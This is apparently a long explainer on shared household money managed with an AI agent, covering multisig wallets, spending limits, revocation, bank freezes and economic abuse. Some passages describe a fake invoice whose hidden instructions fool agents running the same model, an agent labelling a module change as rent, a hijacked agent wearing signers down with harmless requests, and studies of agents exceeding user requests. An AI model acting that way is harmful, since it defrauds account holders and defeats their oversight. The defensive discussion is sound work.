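| 2-of-3: Ana, Ben and a neutral third party | The third party decides | Ben and the third party can still pay |

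A 1-of-2 wallet is either-to-sign, meaning Ana or Ben can approve a payment alone. It suits small sums that each would trust the other with completely. Adding the agent as a third signer while still requiring only one signature would be reckless, because the agent could then make payments without approval from Ana or Ben.

A 2-of-2 wallet needs both holders to sign, so either can veto a payment, and a lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal. Safe warns that a wallet like this may lock if any owner loses a key, and advises owners to set up a recovery plan.

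A third key solves the problem of a lost key. It also gives whoever holds it a great deal of power.

### The agent as the deciding key

In a 2-of-3 wallet, Ana and Ben can approve any payment they agree on with their own two keys. They need the agent only when one of them is unavailable or refuses. If Ben approves the $6,000 payment and Ana doesn't, it goes through only if the agent signs. The same is true of every dispute between them, whatever the amount.

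When Ana and Ben disagree about a payment, the agent decides the outcome even if it does nothing. If Ben wants to pay and Ana objects, the payment fails without the agent's approval. That may well be the right default, since they can still make the payment later. But if Ben is abusive and Ana needs $3,000 to leave him, the same default lets him block the payment.

If the developer tells the agent to sign whatever either holder asks for, each holder's request gets two signatures, the holder's own and the agent's. The wallet is then either-to-sign again, even though Safe's public record still shows a threshold of two. Worse, Ben and the agent could approve a transaction that removes Ana from the wallet.

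Connolly and colleagues warn against "signing oracles", signers that sign any message they receive. They suggest that digital currency software check whether the relevant people intended a payment. For the household agent, that means signing only what both holders have approved in advance, such as the $2,400 rent, and refusing to help either of them change the signers or the threshold.

If the agent runs on Ben's subscription and he can rewrite its instructions or copy its key, he effectively has two keys and can pay alone. Ana would then be safer with an ordinary 2-of-2 wallet.

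A neutral third party, such as a lawyer or trusted friend, has the same power in a dispute but can telephone Ana, hear both sides and wait for a court. A professional can also agree in writing to sign only on joint instructions, on a court order, or after one holder has proved that a key is lost. The drawbacks are fees, delay, and the risk that the third party favours one holder. This arrangement is better for savings that Ana and Ben rarely touch, and the agent can still prepare the payments.

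### Calculating the risk of theft and lock-out

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. In a separate calculation, suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost. The 5% is only an illustration, and the risks for real keys vary widely.

A thief who wants the money needs as many keys as the threshold:

- 1-of-2: at least one key, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%
- 2-of-2: both keys, 0.05² = 0.25%
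- 2-of-3: exactly two keys or all three, 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

A lock-out happens when too few keys are left to meet the threshold. That takes two lost keys in a 1-of-2 wallet, one in a 2-of-2 wallet and two in a 2-of-3 wallet.

| Set-up | Theft of funds | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |

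The two-key wallets reduce one risk but increase the other. Each has a combined theft and lock-out risk of about 10%, which is no better than a single key. A 2-of-3 wallet has a combined risk of 1.45%. On $9,600, that is an average loss of about $139, compared with $960 at 10%.

These figures assume that the thief is a stranger. Ben already has a key, so in a 2-of-3 wallet he can complete a payment by getting either Ana's key or the agent's. If he has a 5% chance of getting each key, his chance of success is 9.75%. In a 2-of-2 wallet he would need Ana's key, so his chance is 5%. Adding the agent's key therefore nearly doubles the risk from Ben. He may not have to steal that key if he can persuade the agent to sign.

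The figures also leave out deception. Thieves have emptied multi-signature wallets without stealing any keys, by tricking the signers into approving the wrong transaction.

### When several keys fail together

The probability that two keys both fail is the probability that one fails, multiplied by the probability that the other fails *given that the first has*. The 0.25% figure for a 2-of-2 wallet assumes that the second probability is still 5%, but it can be much higher if the keys have something in common.

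If Ben's key and the agent's key are both on Ben's laptop, the 2-of-3 wallet is no safer than a wallet with one key, despite the added complexity. Malware that infects the laptop can steal both keys at once. If that has a 5% chance of happening, the risk of theft rises from 0.725% to 5%, because Ana's key no longer makes any difference. If the laptop is lost and there is no backup, Ana can't pay alone.

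Backups can also undo the separation. Many wallets back up a key as a list of words called a seed phrase, and anyone who reads the list can recreate the wallet on another device. If Ana and Ben keep their lists in the same drawer, a burglar can steal both or a house fire can destroy them.

Agents on separate computers can still fail together. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a key to a personal agent, and both agents use the same model. A fake invoice with hidden instructions that fools Ana's agent will probably fool Ben's too. If it has a 5% chance of fooling the first agent and, when it does, a 60% chance of fooling the second, the chance of losing the money is 3%. If each agent had an independent 5% chance of being fooled, it would be 0.25%. Using models from two companies might reduce the risk, but not necessarily to 0.25%, since the same invoice can fool different models.

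A better arrangement would put Ana's and Ben's keys on separate devices, with backups in different buildings, and have at least one person read each large payment before signing it.

### Who owns the money in the wallet

A threshold determines who can move the money but doesn't affect who owns it. Safe calls every approved signer an "owner", which is misleading because a signer such as the household agent could own none of the money.

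English law makes the same distinction. According to A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, treats control as a question of fact. A person controls a crypto-asset if they can use it and can give or deny other people access to it.

In March 2026, an expert panel of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a guide to control for judges and lawyers. The stated purpose of LawtechUK's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* is to help identify the legal or equitable owners. How people control a wallet may therefore be evidence of who owns it, but it isn't conclusive. A 2-of-2 wallet might suggest that Ana and Ben meant to own the money together, or only that they were worried about theft.

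According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), the UKJT's non-binding guide covers multi-signature wallets and advises courts to look at how people actually exercise control in the system in question. The guide also contrasts a private key with a bank password. Someone who gets into a bank's system and deletes a balance doesn't cancel the bank's debt to its customer, but someone with a private key can move the asset whatever a court has decided.

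That difference would hurt Ana because she would have no bank to claim against if Ben and the agent met a wallet's threshold. If a bank ignored a both-to-sign mandate, she could claim against it, as the innocent holder did in *Catlin*.

The American rules on net contributions may not help Ana either, because they cover accounts at financial institutions, and a wallet that she and Ben run themselves probably doesn't count as one. A court might still consider how much each of them paid in, but Ana couldn't count on the statutory formula that gives her $7,800.

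A recent English case shows that someone can control bitcoin without owning it, though the case concerned one spouse's wallet and not a shared one. In *Yuen v Li* (2026), Ping Fai Yuen sued over 2,323 bitcoin worth between £160 million and £180 million. Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law* calls him the lawful owner, although anyone with his 24-word seed phrase could have recreated the wallet. Somebody moved the bitcoin in August 2023 without his knowledge. Before trial, Mr Justice Cotter said that Yuen had shown "a very high probability of success" against his wife, according to 2BR, a barristers' chambers.

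The judge nevertheless struck out the claim for conversion, because English law limits conversion to physical things. This would matter to Ana, who would usually claim conversion over a joint bank account in the US. Reed Smith notes that conversion claims over cryptocurrency have succeeded in some other countries. DLA Piper lists the main remaining options in England as proprietary restitution, unjust enrichment and breach of confidence. The first two recover property or a gain that someone else shouldn't have. Yuen's claim for trespass to goods also survived for the time being, so DLA Piper goes slightly too far in saying that traditional torts are unavailable.

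No reported ruling appears to have decided what share of a jointly controlled wallet each person owns. The closest case concerned Hector DAO, an investment project that had run its treasury through a multi-signature wallet. On 19 February 2024, the High Court of the British Virgin Islands appointed interim receivers, people who take charge of disputed property. OffshoreAlert's *Hector Enterprise Inc. v. Hector DAO et al* (2024) contains the order.

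DL News reports that $9.3 million moved that day to a new 3-of-3 Safe, and that the old wallet's signers lost their places. The court had put the receivers in control to preserve the money, leaving for later who would get it. With the 5% figures above, their wallet has about a 0.01% risk of theft but a 14.3% risk of lock-out. Professionals with good backups may reasonably accept that, but a 3-of-3 wallet would be a poor choice for a household.

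Even if Ana wins a judgment, she may not be able to collect. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026), on a New York dispute over dormant wallets, points out that nobody can transfer bitcoin without the private keys. A court can order Ben to sign and punish him if he refuses, but it can't produce his signature, so Ana's money stays in a 2-of-2 wallet until he signs.

The judgment is easier to enforce if a neutral third party holds a key. If the court decides that $7,800 belongs to Ana, she and the third party can send it to her with their two keys, even if Ben refuses. Ana and Ben should sign a short agreement when they create the wallet, stating who owns what and which court orders the third party must follow, and give the third party a copy.

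## Limiting what the agent's own key can spend

With a 2-of-2 wallet, Ana and Ben must both sign even for a $12 prescription. They can avoid this by giving the agent a separate key that works only for small payments, while they remain the only two owners. Larger payments still need both signatures.

An ordinary private key is a poor fit for an agent because anyone who has it can spend everything in the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, lists of approved payees, time limits and a quick way to cancel access. It also recommends enforcing the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. A limit in the wallet's code still applies if a thief copies the agent's key.

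### A spending limit on a Safe

Safe's allowance module is an add-on contract that can pay from the wallet up to a set amount. According to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*, the spender can be a person or a bot and doesn't have to be an owner. A limit of $200 a day would work as follows:

1. Ana and Ben sign a transaction that registers the agent's address as a spender and sets the limit. If this is the wallet's first spending limit, the transaction also enables the module.
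2. Once that transaction has gone through, the agent can sign a $180 payment with its own key.
3. The module adds the $180 to what the agent has spent since the last reset, and pays if the total is $200 or less.
4. If the total is higher, the payment needs both holders' signatures.

The module doesn't restrict who receives the money. It also limits each currency separately, so an agent allowed $200 a day in each of two dollar-tracking currencies can spend $400 a day.

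Developers can set the limit in code, but they should check the amount. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* describes a daily limit of 10 USDC (a currency that tracks the dollar), but its code sets the limit to 1. The contract counts in millionths of a USDC, so $200 is entered as 200,000,000. The sample code also loads an owner's private key, so Ana and Ben should run it on a computer that the agent can't access.

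The module's version also matters. Version 1.0.0 includes three security fixes, according to Candide, which provides wallet software for developers. In version 0.1.1, some failed transfers counted towards the limit.

### Smart accounts and session keys

A Safe is one kind of smart account, an account whose own code decides which signatures are enough for a payment. ERC-4337 gives smart accounts on Ethereum a common way to send transactions. Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *EIP-4337*, proposed the basic procedure:

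1. The agent's software writes a "UserOperation", a request that contains the payment details and a signature.
2. A "bundler" combines it with other people's requests and sends them to a shared contract called the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint runs the account's validation code. If the code accepts the request, the account makes the payment.

The validation code can accept a session key, which works only for certain actions and usually for a limited time. Ana and Ben's account could normally require both their signatures but accept the agent's session key for up to $200 a day until the end of the month.

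ERC-4337 doesn't define spending limits for an agent's key, so a wallet that supports it may have no way to restrict an agent. *ERC-4337*, a retrospective by a smart account developer (Lee, 2026), reports about 1.22 billion UserOperations by mid-2026, most of them from services that paid their users' transaction fees. In Lee's experience, session keys were useful mainly where repeated signing had become a real nuisance. An agent that buys groceries every few days is arguably such a case.

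### Delegation with ERC-7710 and ERC-7715

Two proposals would give wallets a common way to grant limited permissions. One of them, *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), would have the agent present its permission to a contract called a Delegation Manager, which checks the permission and then calls the account to make the payment.

The proposal doesn't define the limits. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, adds contracts that enforce them. According to MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*, these contracts track spending separately for each delegation. If Ana and Ben created a delegation of $200 a day to replace one of $100 but forgot to cancel the old one, the agent could spend $300 a day.

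*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) describes how an app asks a wallet for a permission. The app states the type of permission, the amount and possibly an expiry time. The wallet must display the request clearly, and the user approves or rejects it. The wallet may grant a different amount than the app requested. In the proposal's example, the amount granted is 65,536 times the amount requested. This is probably a mistake, but it is a good reason to check what the wallet granted.

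The request format has no field for a second person's approval, so for a 2-of-2 account, the wallet's own code would have to collect both signatures before granting a request.

### Circle's agent wallet

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers an agent wallet that can cap spending per transaction, per day, per week and per month. A developer sets all four caps with one command. The example in Circle's documentation allows $100 per transaction, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month.

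The caps don't restrict which contracts the agent can call, so Circle advises developers to add a list of approved contracts. That list may not restrict whom the agent can pay, because paying someone in USDC means calling the USDC contract and giving it the payee's address. An agent allowed to call that contract might be able to pay anyone.

To confirm a change to the caps, Circle emails a one-time code to the address linked to the agent's session. If that is Ben's address, he can apparently raise the caps without Ana. If the household agent can read the inbox, it may be able to raise them itself. Ana and Ben should use an address that the agent can't read, though anyone who controls that inbox can still change the caps.

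The table shows the status of each option in late 2026 and where software enforces the limit.

| Option | Status | Where the limit is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Safe's allowance module | In use | In the module's contract |
| ERC-4337 | Final standard | In each account's own code, if it has a limit |
| Session keys | A technique used by several wallets | In the account that accepts the key |
| ERC-7710 | Still a draft in April 2026 | In the contracts that check the delegation |
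| ERC-7715 | Still a draft in April 2026, but MetaMask and another wallet, TokenPocket, support it | In the wallet that grants the permission |
| Circle's agent wallet | In use | Apparently in Circle's own systems |

### A policy of $200 a day at listed payees

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the agent may spend $200 a day at a listed supermarket and pharmacy, both of which accept their currency. Any other payment needs both their signatures. The wallet's code has to check the payee and the day's total for each payment.

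| Request | Already spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to the supermarket | $0 | The agent can pay alone |
| $30 to the pharmacy | $180 | Both holders must sign, since the total would be $210 |
| $15 to the pharmacy | $180 | The agent can pay alone |
| $5 to an unlisted café | $195 | Both holders must sign |
| $6,000 to Ben | $195 | Both holders must sign |

Safe's allowance module can't enforce this policy by itself because it would let the agent pay the café. Ana and Ben would need a custom module, or a delegation that also checks the payee. ZarPay, a multi-signer wallet on the Solana blockchain, can store a list of permitted recipients with each spending limit. If a developer forgets to fill in the list, the agent can pay anyone.

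In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes a similar contract that could, for example, let an agent spend $10 a day on cloud services and require the user's approval for anything more. Acharya analyses how the design would resist various attacks but reports no experiment, and acknowledges that an agent could still make bad payments within its limits.

If Ana and Ben review the payments once a week, the most the agent can misspend before they notice is:

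7 × $200 = $1,400

With a $200 daily limit, the account holders could lose at most $1,400 between weekly reviews, about 15% of their $9,600, if the limit resets when they do the review. If it resets at midnight and they check at noon every Monday, the agent could spend $200 on Monday afternoon, $200 on each of the next six days and another $200 the following Monday morning, for a total of $1,600. MetaMask's agent wallet has a rolling limit that covers the previous 24 hours, which would keep the maximum at $1,400 whenever they check. Coinbase's agent wallet caps spending per transaction and per session, so the weekly maximum would depend on how many sessions the agent can start.

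The calculation also assumes that Ana and Ben stop the agent as soon as they find a problem. In a 2-of-2 Safe, removing a spending limit requires both signatures, and the limit stays in force until the removal goes through. If Ben refuses to sign, the agent could spend another $1,400 the following week.

A limit of $50 a day would reduce the weekly maximum to $350, but most supermarket trips would then need two signatures, and Ana and Ben might soon start signing without checking the payments.

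### Why enabling a module needs both signatures

A module can pay without the owners' usual signatures, so only its own code limits what it can take. The allowance module stops the agent at $200 a day, but another module might have no limit. If Ben could enable a module alone, he could use one that sent him all $9,600, and the 2-of-2 threshold wouldn't protect Ana.

Safe requires the full threshold of owner signatures to enable a module. Developers of other wallets should require the same for any change that gives someone more power to spend, such as adding a payee, raising a limit or replacing an owner. The agent's own key should never be able to make these changes.

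Ana should also check which modules are enabled before she puts money into the wallet. If Ben created the wallet alone and added her later, a module he enabled at the start would still work.

### Parity, Ronin and Bybit

Requiring several signatures has failed to prevent some large losses. In July 2017, an attacker took about $30 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from multi-signature wallets made by the company Parity. Anyone could run the code that set a wallet's owners, so the attacker used it to become the owner. That November, someone used a similar flaw to take over a shared contract that many Parity wallets relied on, then deleted it, which froze about $150 million.

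In March 2022, attackers took more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys, but one company, Sky Mavis, controlled four. The attackers obtained those four and got the fifth signature through an old permission that nobody had cancelled. Requiring five signatures didn't protect the money because the keys weren't independent enough. Sky Mavis didn't discover the theft for six days.

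In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which kept the money in a Safe wallet that needed several signatures. The attackers altered the web interface that the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer. The signers' genuine signatures unknowingly approved a change to the wallet's code that gave the attackers control.

Ana and Ben face the same problem when they approve the agent's proposals. The agent could describe a transaction as "October rent" when it enables a module. A signature protects them only if the person signing can see and understand the transaction. A second signature doesn't help if both holders trust the same false description.

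An Ethereum working group introduced a partial remedy in May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a standard called ERC-7730, which lets wallets describe a transaction's effects in plain language instead of code. Anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers check it, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. A wallet that trusts the wrong source could still mislead Ana, so for large payments she should use a separate device to check the payee, the amount, and any change to the owners, modules or limits. She shouldn't sign a transaction if she can't tell what it does.

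*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an approver needs may not be in the action itself, so even a clear description can leave it out. Suppose the agent asks Ana to add Harbour Supplies, a company owned by Ben's brother, to the payee list. The request looks harmless, but if she approves it, the agent can send the company up to $1,400 a week without asking her again. The wallet should therefore show her how much a new payee could receive.

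### How carefully people approve requests

People also approve requests they could have recognised as going too far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

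One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. A third group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, including spending money.

| Group | Share of requests for the seven extra actions that people approved |
|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 40.3% |
| A model handled some actions | 46.1% |
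| Set their own rules | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it left most decisions for later. The 66.8% approval rate covers only the actions that the "ask" rules sent back to participants. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't see the requests, which may have raised it. But even including the actions that the "allow" and "never" rules decided, about 60% of the extra actions in this group went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group.

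Yan's study measured approvals but not fatigue, so its results don't show that people were tired. The participants also had no money at stake, and some may have wanted the extra actions. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was not a reckless choice. Recruitment for the third group continued after the others had finished, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

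Ana and Ben could still approve some bad payments. If each approved 40.3% of unwanted requests independently, they would both approve about 16% of them. The real figure could be much higher, because they would see the same description and each might assume that the other had checked it.

Some evidence from software suggests that too many approval requests wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had acted without asking, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompts didn't give users enough information. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the analysis covered only reported problems, it can't show how often approval works.

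Attackers could exploit this fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic consider it a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it. A hijacked agent could send Ana a dozen harmless requests before one that would empty the wallet. The wallet could limit how many requests the agent can send in a day, and show requests to change its owners or modules on a different screen from ordinary payments.

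The agent also shouldn't treat Ana's approval of its last ten requests as a reason to raise its own limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether people are still attentive. Ana and Ben could test themselves with an occasional false payment request, but signing it would authorize a real transaction, so the request should send the money back to the same wallet. If they both signed, they would lose at most a small network fee. The paper also recommends that the person checking an action not be someone who benefits from it, so Ana's signature is the one that counts as a check on Ben's $6,000 transfer.

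## Pausing the agent when the holders disagree

Suppose that on Monday Ana agrees to Ben's $6,000 transfer from their joint bank account, and the household agent schedules it for 5 p.m. on Friday. An hour before then, Ana tells the agent not to send it.

The agent should hold the transfer immediately, because a delay would usually cost Ben much less than a wrong payment would cost Ana. Although Ana agreed on Monday, a principal can generally withdraw a legal agent's authority at any time before the agent uses it.

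### The hour before the transfer

If the transfer is still in the agent's own queue, the agent can hold it. If the agent has already scheduled it at the bank with Ben's login, the bank will pay at 5 p.m. even if Ana has told the agent to stop it. The agent would have to use Ben's login to cancel the payment for Ana, so it needs an earlier agreement that either holder can stop a large transfer. Without one, it should tell Ana to try to cancel the payment herself or phone the bank. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping large transfers in the agent's queue until they are due.

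With the transfer in its own queue, the agent would do the following:

1. At 4:00, it holds the transfer and anything that would have the same effect, such as twelve payments of $500 or a payment to Ben's brother.
2. By 4:05, it tells Ana privately that no money has moved, but that Ben will notice and can still use the banking app. It asks whether it may tell him that she objected.
3. If she wants to block the app as well, it tells her to write to the bank, and warns her that the bank may inform Ben and block her too.
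4. By 4:30, it tells Ben that it won't send the money at 5:00, so that he can make other arrangements if his tax is due. Unless Ana has agreed to be named, it gives no reason, but it doesn't invent a technical fault.
5. It sends the money later only if both of them approve again. If they haven't by Monday, it cancels the order, so that nobody can release a forgotten transfer weeks later.

Because the account has only two holders, Ben will probably guess the reason, so Ana should hear what he is about to learn before he does.

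If Ben then makes the transfer in the app, the agent should reserve next month's rent from what remains.

### What to stop and what to keep paying

An objection to one payment is no reason to stop the others. More serious events call for a wider pause.

| Event | What the agent stops | What it keeps paying | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder objects to a payment | That payment and any substitute | Everything else | Ana and Ben |
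| The holders give opposite orders | The payment they disagree about | Bills that both approved earlier | Ana and Ben, or a court if they can't agree |
| A holder openly announces a separation | Transfers to either holder, new payees and higher limits | Rent, utilities, insurance, loan repayments and the usual groceries | Ana and Ben, with lawyers if necessary |
| A holder confides that the other is abusive | Nothing that the other would notice | The same bills as before | The holder who confided, with specialist help if she wants it |
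| A holder no longer seems to understand payments | Unusual payments that rely on that holder's approval | Regular bills | Someone with a power of attorney, or whoever the holder named in advance |
| A holder dies | Everything that uses the dead holder's login, cards, keys or mandates | Bills that the survivor confirms and can pay | The survivor, the executor and the bank |

The agent should keep paying a bill only if both holders approved it before the dispute, the payee's bank details have not changed, and the amount is close to the usual amount. It should also send both holders a list of these bills. *Separation and your banking*, from first direct, points out that a couple may need to cancel or move bills and insurance paid from a joint account.

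Ana and Ben may come to disagree even about rent. While they share the home, each payment counts against both of them. Once Ben moves out, the rent arguably benefits only Ana, and the full $2,400 could count against her. The agent should keep paying, because missing the rent could harm them both, but it should record the date Ben left.

The agent shouldn't reveal a separation by reacting to private signs of one. If Ana asks the agent to find her a flat and it then lowers everyone's spending limits, Ben may work out why.

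An agent also can't diagnose dementia. If Ben's mother approves the same bill three times in a day, the agent should check with the person she named in advance, who may not be Ben. A power of attorney doesn't always settle the matter. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Freezing an account* describes a New Zealand case in which Rochelle, her sister and her brother all held power of attorney for their mother. In May 2022 the brother told the bank he feared that his sisters would take out a large sum without his agreement, and the bank froze the accounts. It offered to lift the freeze if all three confirmed in writing how the accounts should operate. It would also accept written instructions from the mother with a medical professional's confirmation, presumably that she could still make the decision.

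After one holder dies, the agent shouldn't assume that the survivor owns everything in the account, since that depends on the account's terms and what the holders intended. It should also look for open mandates from the holder who died, because software that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept them.

For each event, the agent should record the time, the exact instruction, whose login it came from, the status of every payment and what the agent told each holder. The agent can list payments in a log that both holders can read, but it must keep private messages and anything about abuse out of that log.

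### What banks do when they hear of a dispute

A bank that learns of a dispute between holders usually freezes the account or starts requiring every holder's approval. Santander's terms let it require every holder's approval and, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4730583*, cancel cards and stop either holder from paying alone online. A customer, Mr S, asked Santander to stop his co-holder from taking more money out, and found that he needed the co-holder's approval too. The UK ombudsman held that Santander had followed its terms.

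If Ana tells the bank about a dispute, it may block her as well as Ben. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 1979518*, HSBC explained that it would block everyone named on the account once it was told of a dispute, because joint holders have equal rights.

Banks differ on what happens to bills during a freeze. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Relationship breakdowns and banking*, last updated in September 2023, tells New Zealand customers that automatic payments may continue, particularly for loans and insurance. But *What happens in the event of a dispute?*, from the banking app neon, states that neon stops all outgoing payments, including recurring ones. The agent should therefore ask the bank which bills it will pay and tell both holders about any it won't.

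A frozen account can still receive money. If Ana's salary arrives there, she may not be able to withdraw it, even if she can prove it is hers. The New Zealand guidance suggests opening a separate account and having income paid into that. If it's safe to wait, Ana should do this before she reports the dispute.

A freeze has no fixed end date. In New Zealand it lasts until the holders agree or a court orders the bank to lift it. The ombudsman can't order the bank to do so. Ana can't end the freeze sooner by converting the account to her name alone, because both holders have to agree to that change, according to UK Finance's *You and Your Joint Account* (2022).

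American banks often keep more discretion. A sample clause in *Resolving Account Disputes*, from Law Insider's collection of contract terms, lets a bank freeze an account until it receives written proof of who has authority, or require everyone's signature. Another clause in the collection also lets the bank keep following instructions, with no duty to refuse any. So Ana shouldn't rely on a freeze until the bank confirms it.

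She should also say explicitly that there is a dispute. In the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *CS21 000274*, Miss A believed that neither she nor her ex-partner could use their account until the bank had received some documents. In November 2017, her ex-partner transferred all the money out. The bank had no record of a dispute, but it accepted that it should have required both holders' consent if it had known of one.

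### How a court settles rival claims

If Ana and Ben both demand the $9,600, the bank can ask a court to decide who is entitled to it. This procedure, called interpleader, protects the bank from having to pay twice. Ana and Ben argue their claims against each other in a single case.

New York State Senate's *Section 239* sets out a version for savings banks already facing a lawsuit. The bank gives the claimants eight days' notice and asks the court to make them parties to the case. The money can stay at the bank, earning interest, until the final judgment, or the bank can pay it into court and leave the case. The judge may deduct the costs of the case from the disputed money. If these came to $2,000, Ana and Ben would lose more than a fifth of their balance before either received anything.

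A bank has a stronger reason to use this procedure for a both-to-sign account. The Missouri Court of Appeals (1993) considered a certificate of deposit that was in the names of Portell and Kennedy and required both signatures for an early withdrawal. The court held that replacing Kennedy's name with Dalton's would also require both signatures, and that the bank was entitled to interpleader. On Ana and Ben's either-to-sign account, the bank may feel safe paying either of them until it receives written notice.

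In some states a letter may not be enough. A New York savings bank can ignore a rival claim to a deposit unless the claimant also gets a court order or provides a bond that guarantees to cover the bank's losses. An exception applies if the depositor is the claimant's fiduciary and seems about to misuse the money. Louisiana law lets a bank rely on a court order, a bond or an agreement between the parties. These rules fit an outsider claiming someone else's deposit better than they fit a co-holder like Ana, so she would need advice on whether they apply to her.

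The eight days cover only notice, and the case itself can take much longer. Weisbord and Sterk surveyed US joint-account cases decided since 1990 and found that most disputes between holders depended on evidence of what the depositor had intended. As a result, the legal presumptions about shares often did not prevent a trial. Prosecutors may not help either, because they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a withdrawal exceeded what the depositor had allowed.

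### Revoking each kind of access

A pause won't stop a hijacked agent that ignores it, or someone using a copy of the agent's credentials. In either case, Ana and Ben have to cancel each kind of access separately.

| Access | Who can revoke it | Payments under way |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The holder whose login it is, by changing the password and signing out other devices. The bank can block it too | Transfers already scheduled at the bank still go out unless someone cancels them |
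| Open banking consent | The holder who gave it, usually through the bank or the outside firm | In the UK, the holder can't recall a payment after authorising it |
| Card token | The cardholder or the card issuer | Purchases that the issuer has approved can still reach the account |
| Open mandate | AP2 describes no withdrawal message. The agent's provider can delete the mandate and the agent's key, and the Credential Provider may be able to refuse it | The agent waits for a receipt for anything it has already presented |
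| Wallet module or session key | The owners, with as many signatures as the wallet requires | Nobody can reverse a payment that the blockchain has confirmed |

Ana can cancel her own login, consent and token without asking Ben, but his remain in place. Each of them should also check whether replacing a card cancels its tokens, because the issuer may move them to the new card automatically.

Open mandates are the hardest to withdraw. AP2's *Agent Authorization* has the agent store the mandate after the user approves it, but describes no step for withdrawing it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows Credential Providers, card networks and processors to invalidate payment tokens they have issued, but it suggests this as a defence against double spending and gives the user no right to demand it.

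The best protection is a mandate that expires quickly. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task, and one sample mandate in its documentation lasts an hour. If Ben's mandate for the motorbike lasted an hour, Ana would not need to revoke it after that.

Two proposals address this gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, the draft card framework EMVCo published in September 2026 includes shared "Intent Services" that could record whether a user's permission is still active. Nobody has to adopt the framework yet. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed revocation notice that software can verify offline. Schrock, who works for a company developing a related protocol, argues that engineers are defining signed permissions for agents faster than ways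 to retract them. But a valid notice doesn't prove that every shop and bank has seen it, so Ana would still need to know which ones had.

If Ana and Ben have both signed a transfer from a shared 2-of-2 Safe wallet but nobody has submitted it, Ben can still submit it after Ana changes her mind. To block it, they would both have to sign a replacement transaction, so Ana should sign large transfers only when she is ready for the money to leave.

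### Economic abuse through shared accounts

UK law defines economic abuse as behaviour that substantially harms someone's ability to get, use or keep money or property, or to obtain goods and services. The best recent figures come from *Counting the Cost* (Wilson-Garwood, 2025), a report for the charity Surviving Economic Abuse. Ipsos surveyed 2,849 UK women online between 25 October and 1 November 2024. It recruited extra women from ethnic minorities and weighted the results to match the population.

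About 15% of the women had experienced economic abuse from a partner or ex-partner in the previous 12 months.

| What happened in the past year | Share of all women surveyed |
|---|---|
| A partner or ex-partner stole their money | 6% |
| He or she controlled access to their personal bank account | 5% |
| He or she kept login details for important accounts from them | 4% |
| He or she denied them any information about a joint account | 3% |

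The 3% is a share of all women, including those with no joint account, so the rate among joint holders must be higher. Among the women who had experienced economic abuse, 23% said it had stopped them from leaving the relationship. Separation didn't always end the abuse, since 8% of all the women reported abuse by an ex-partner.

The survey included only women, relied on what they remembered and were willing to disclose, and drew on an opt-in online research panel. The invitation mentioned abusive behaviour, which could have attracted some women with experience of it and put off others. An earlier poll, Surviving Economic Abuse's *SEA Survey findings* (2023), found that 7% had a partner or ex-partner who controlled or tried to control their personal account. The difference from this survey's 5% is weak evidence of a decline because it could come from the samples or the wording.

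Of the women who had experienced economic abuse, 44% reported no other kind of domestic abuse, so an agent that looked only for threats or violence would miss many cases. The agent also shouldn't wait for someone to say "abuse", because 42% had sought no help. And 21% had received threatening, offensive or unwanted messages with money transfers. If Ben and Ana have separated and he asks the agent to send her $1 with an angry note, it should refuse to pass on the note.

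A holder may also approve a payment under coercion. Surviving Economic Abuse asked 2,000 women aged 16 to 24 whether a partner had got into their accounts without consent or because they were "scared to refuse" (*SEA 2026 Young People’s Impact Poll*, 2026). An agent that receives Ana's password or approval can't tell whether she gave it freely.

### Whether to alert the other holder

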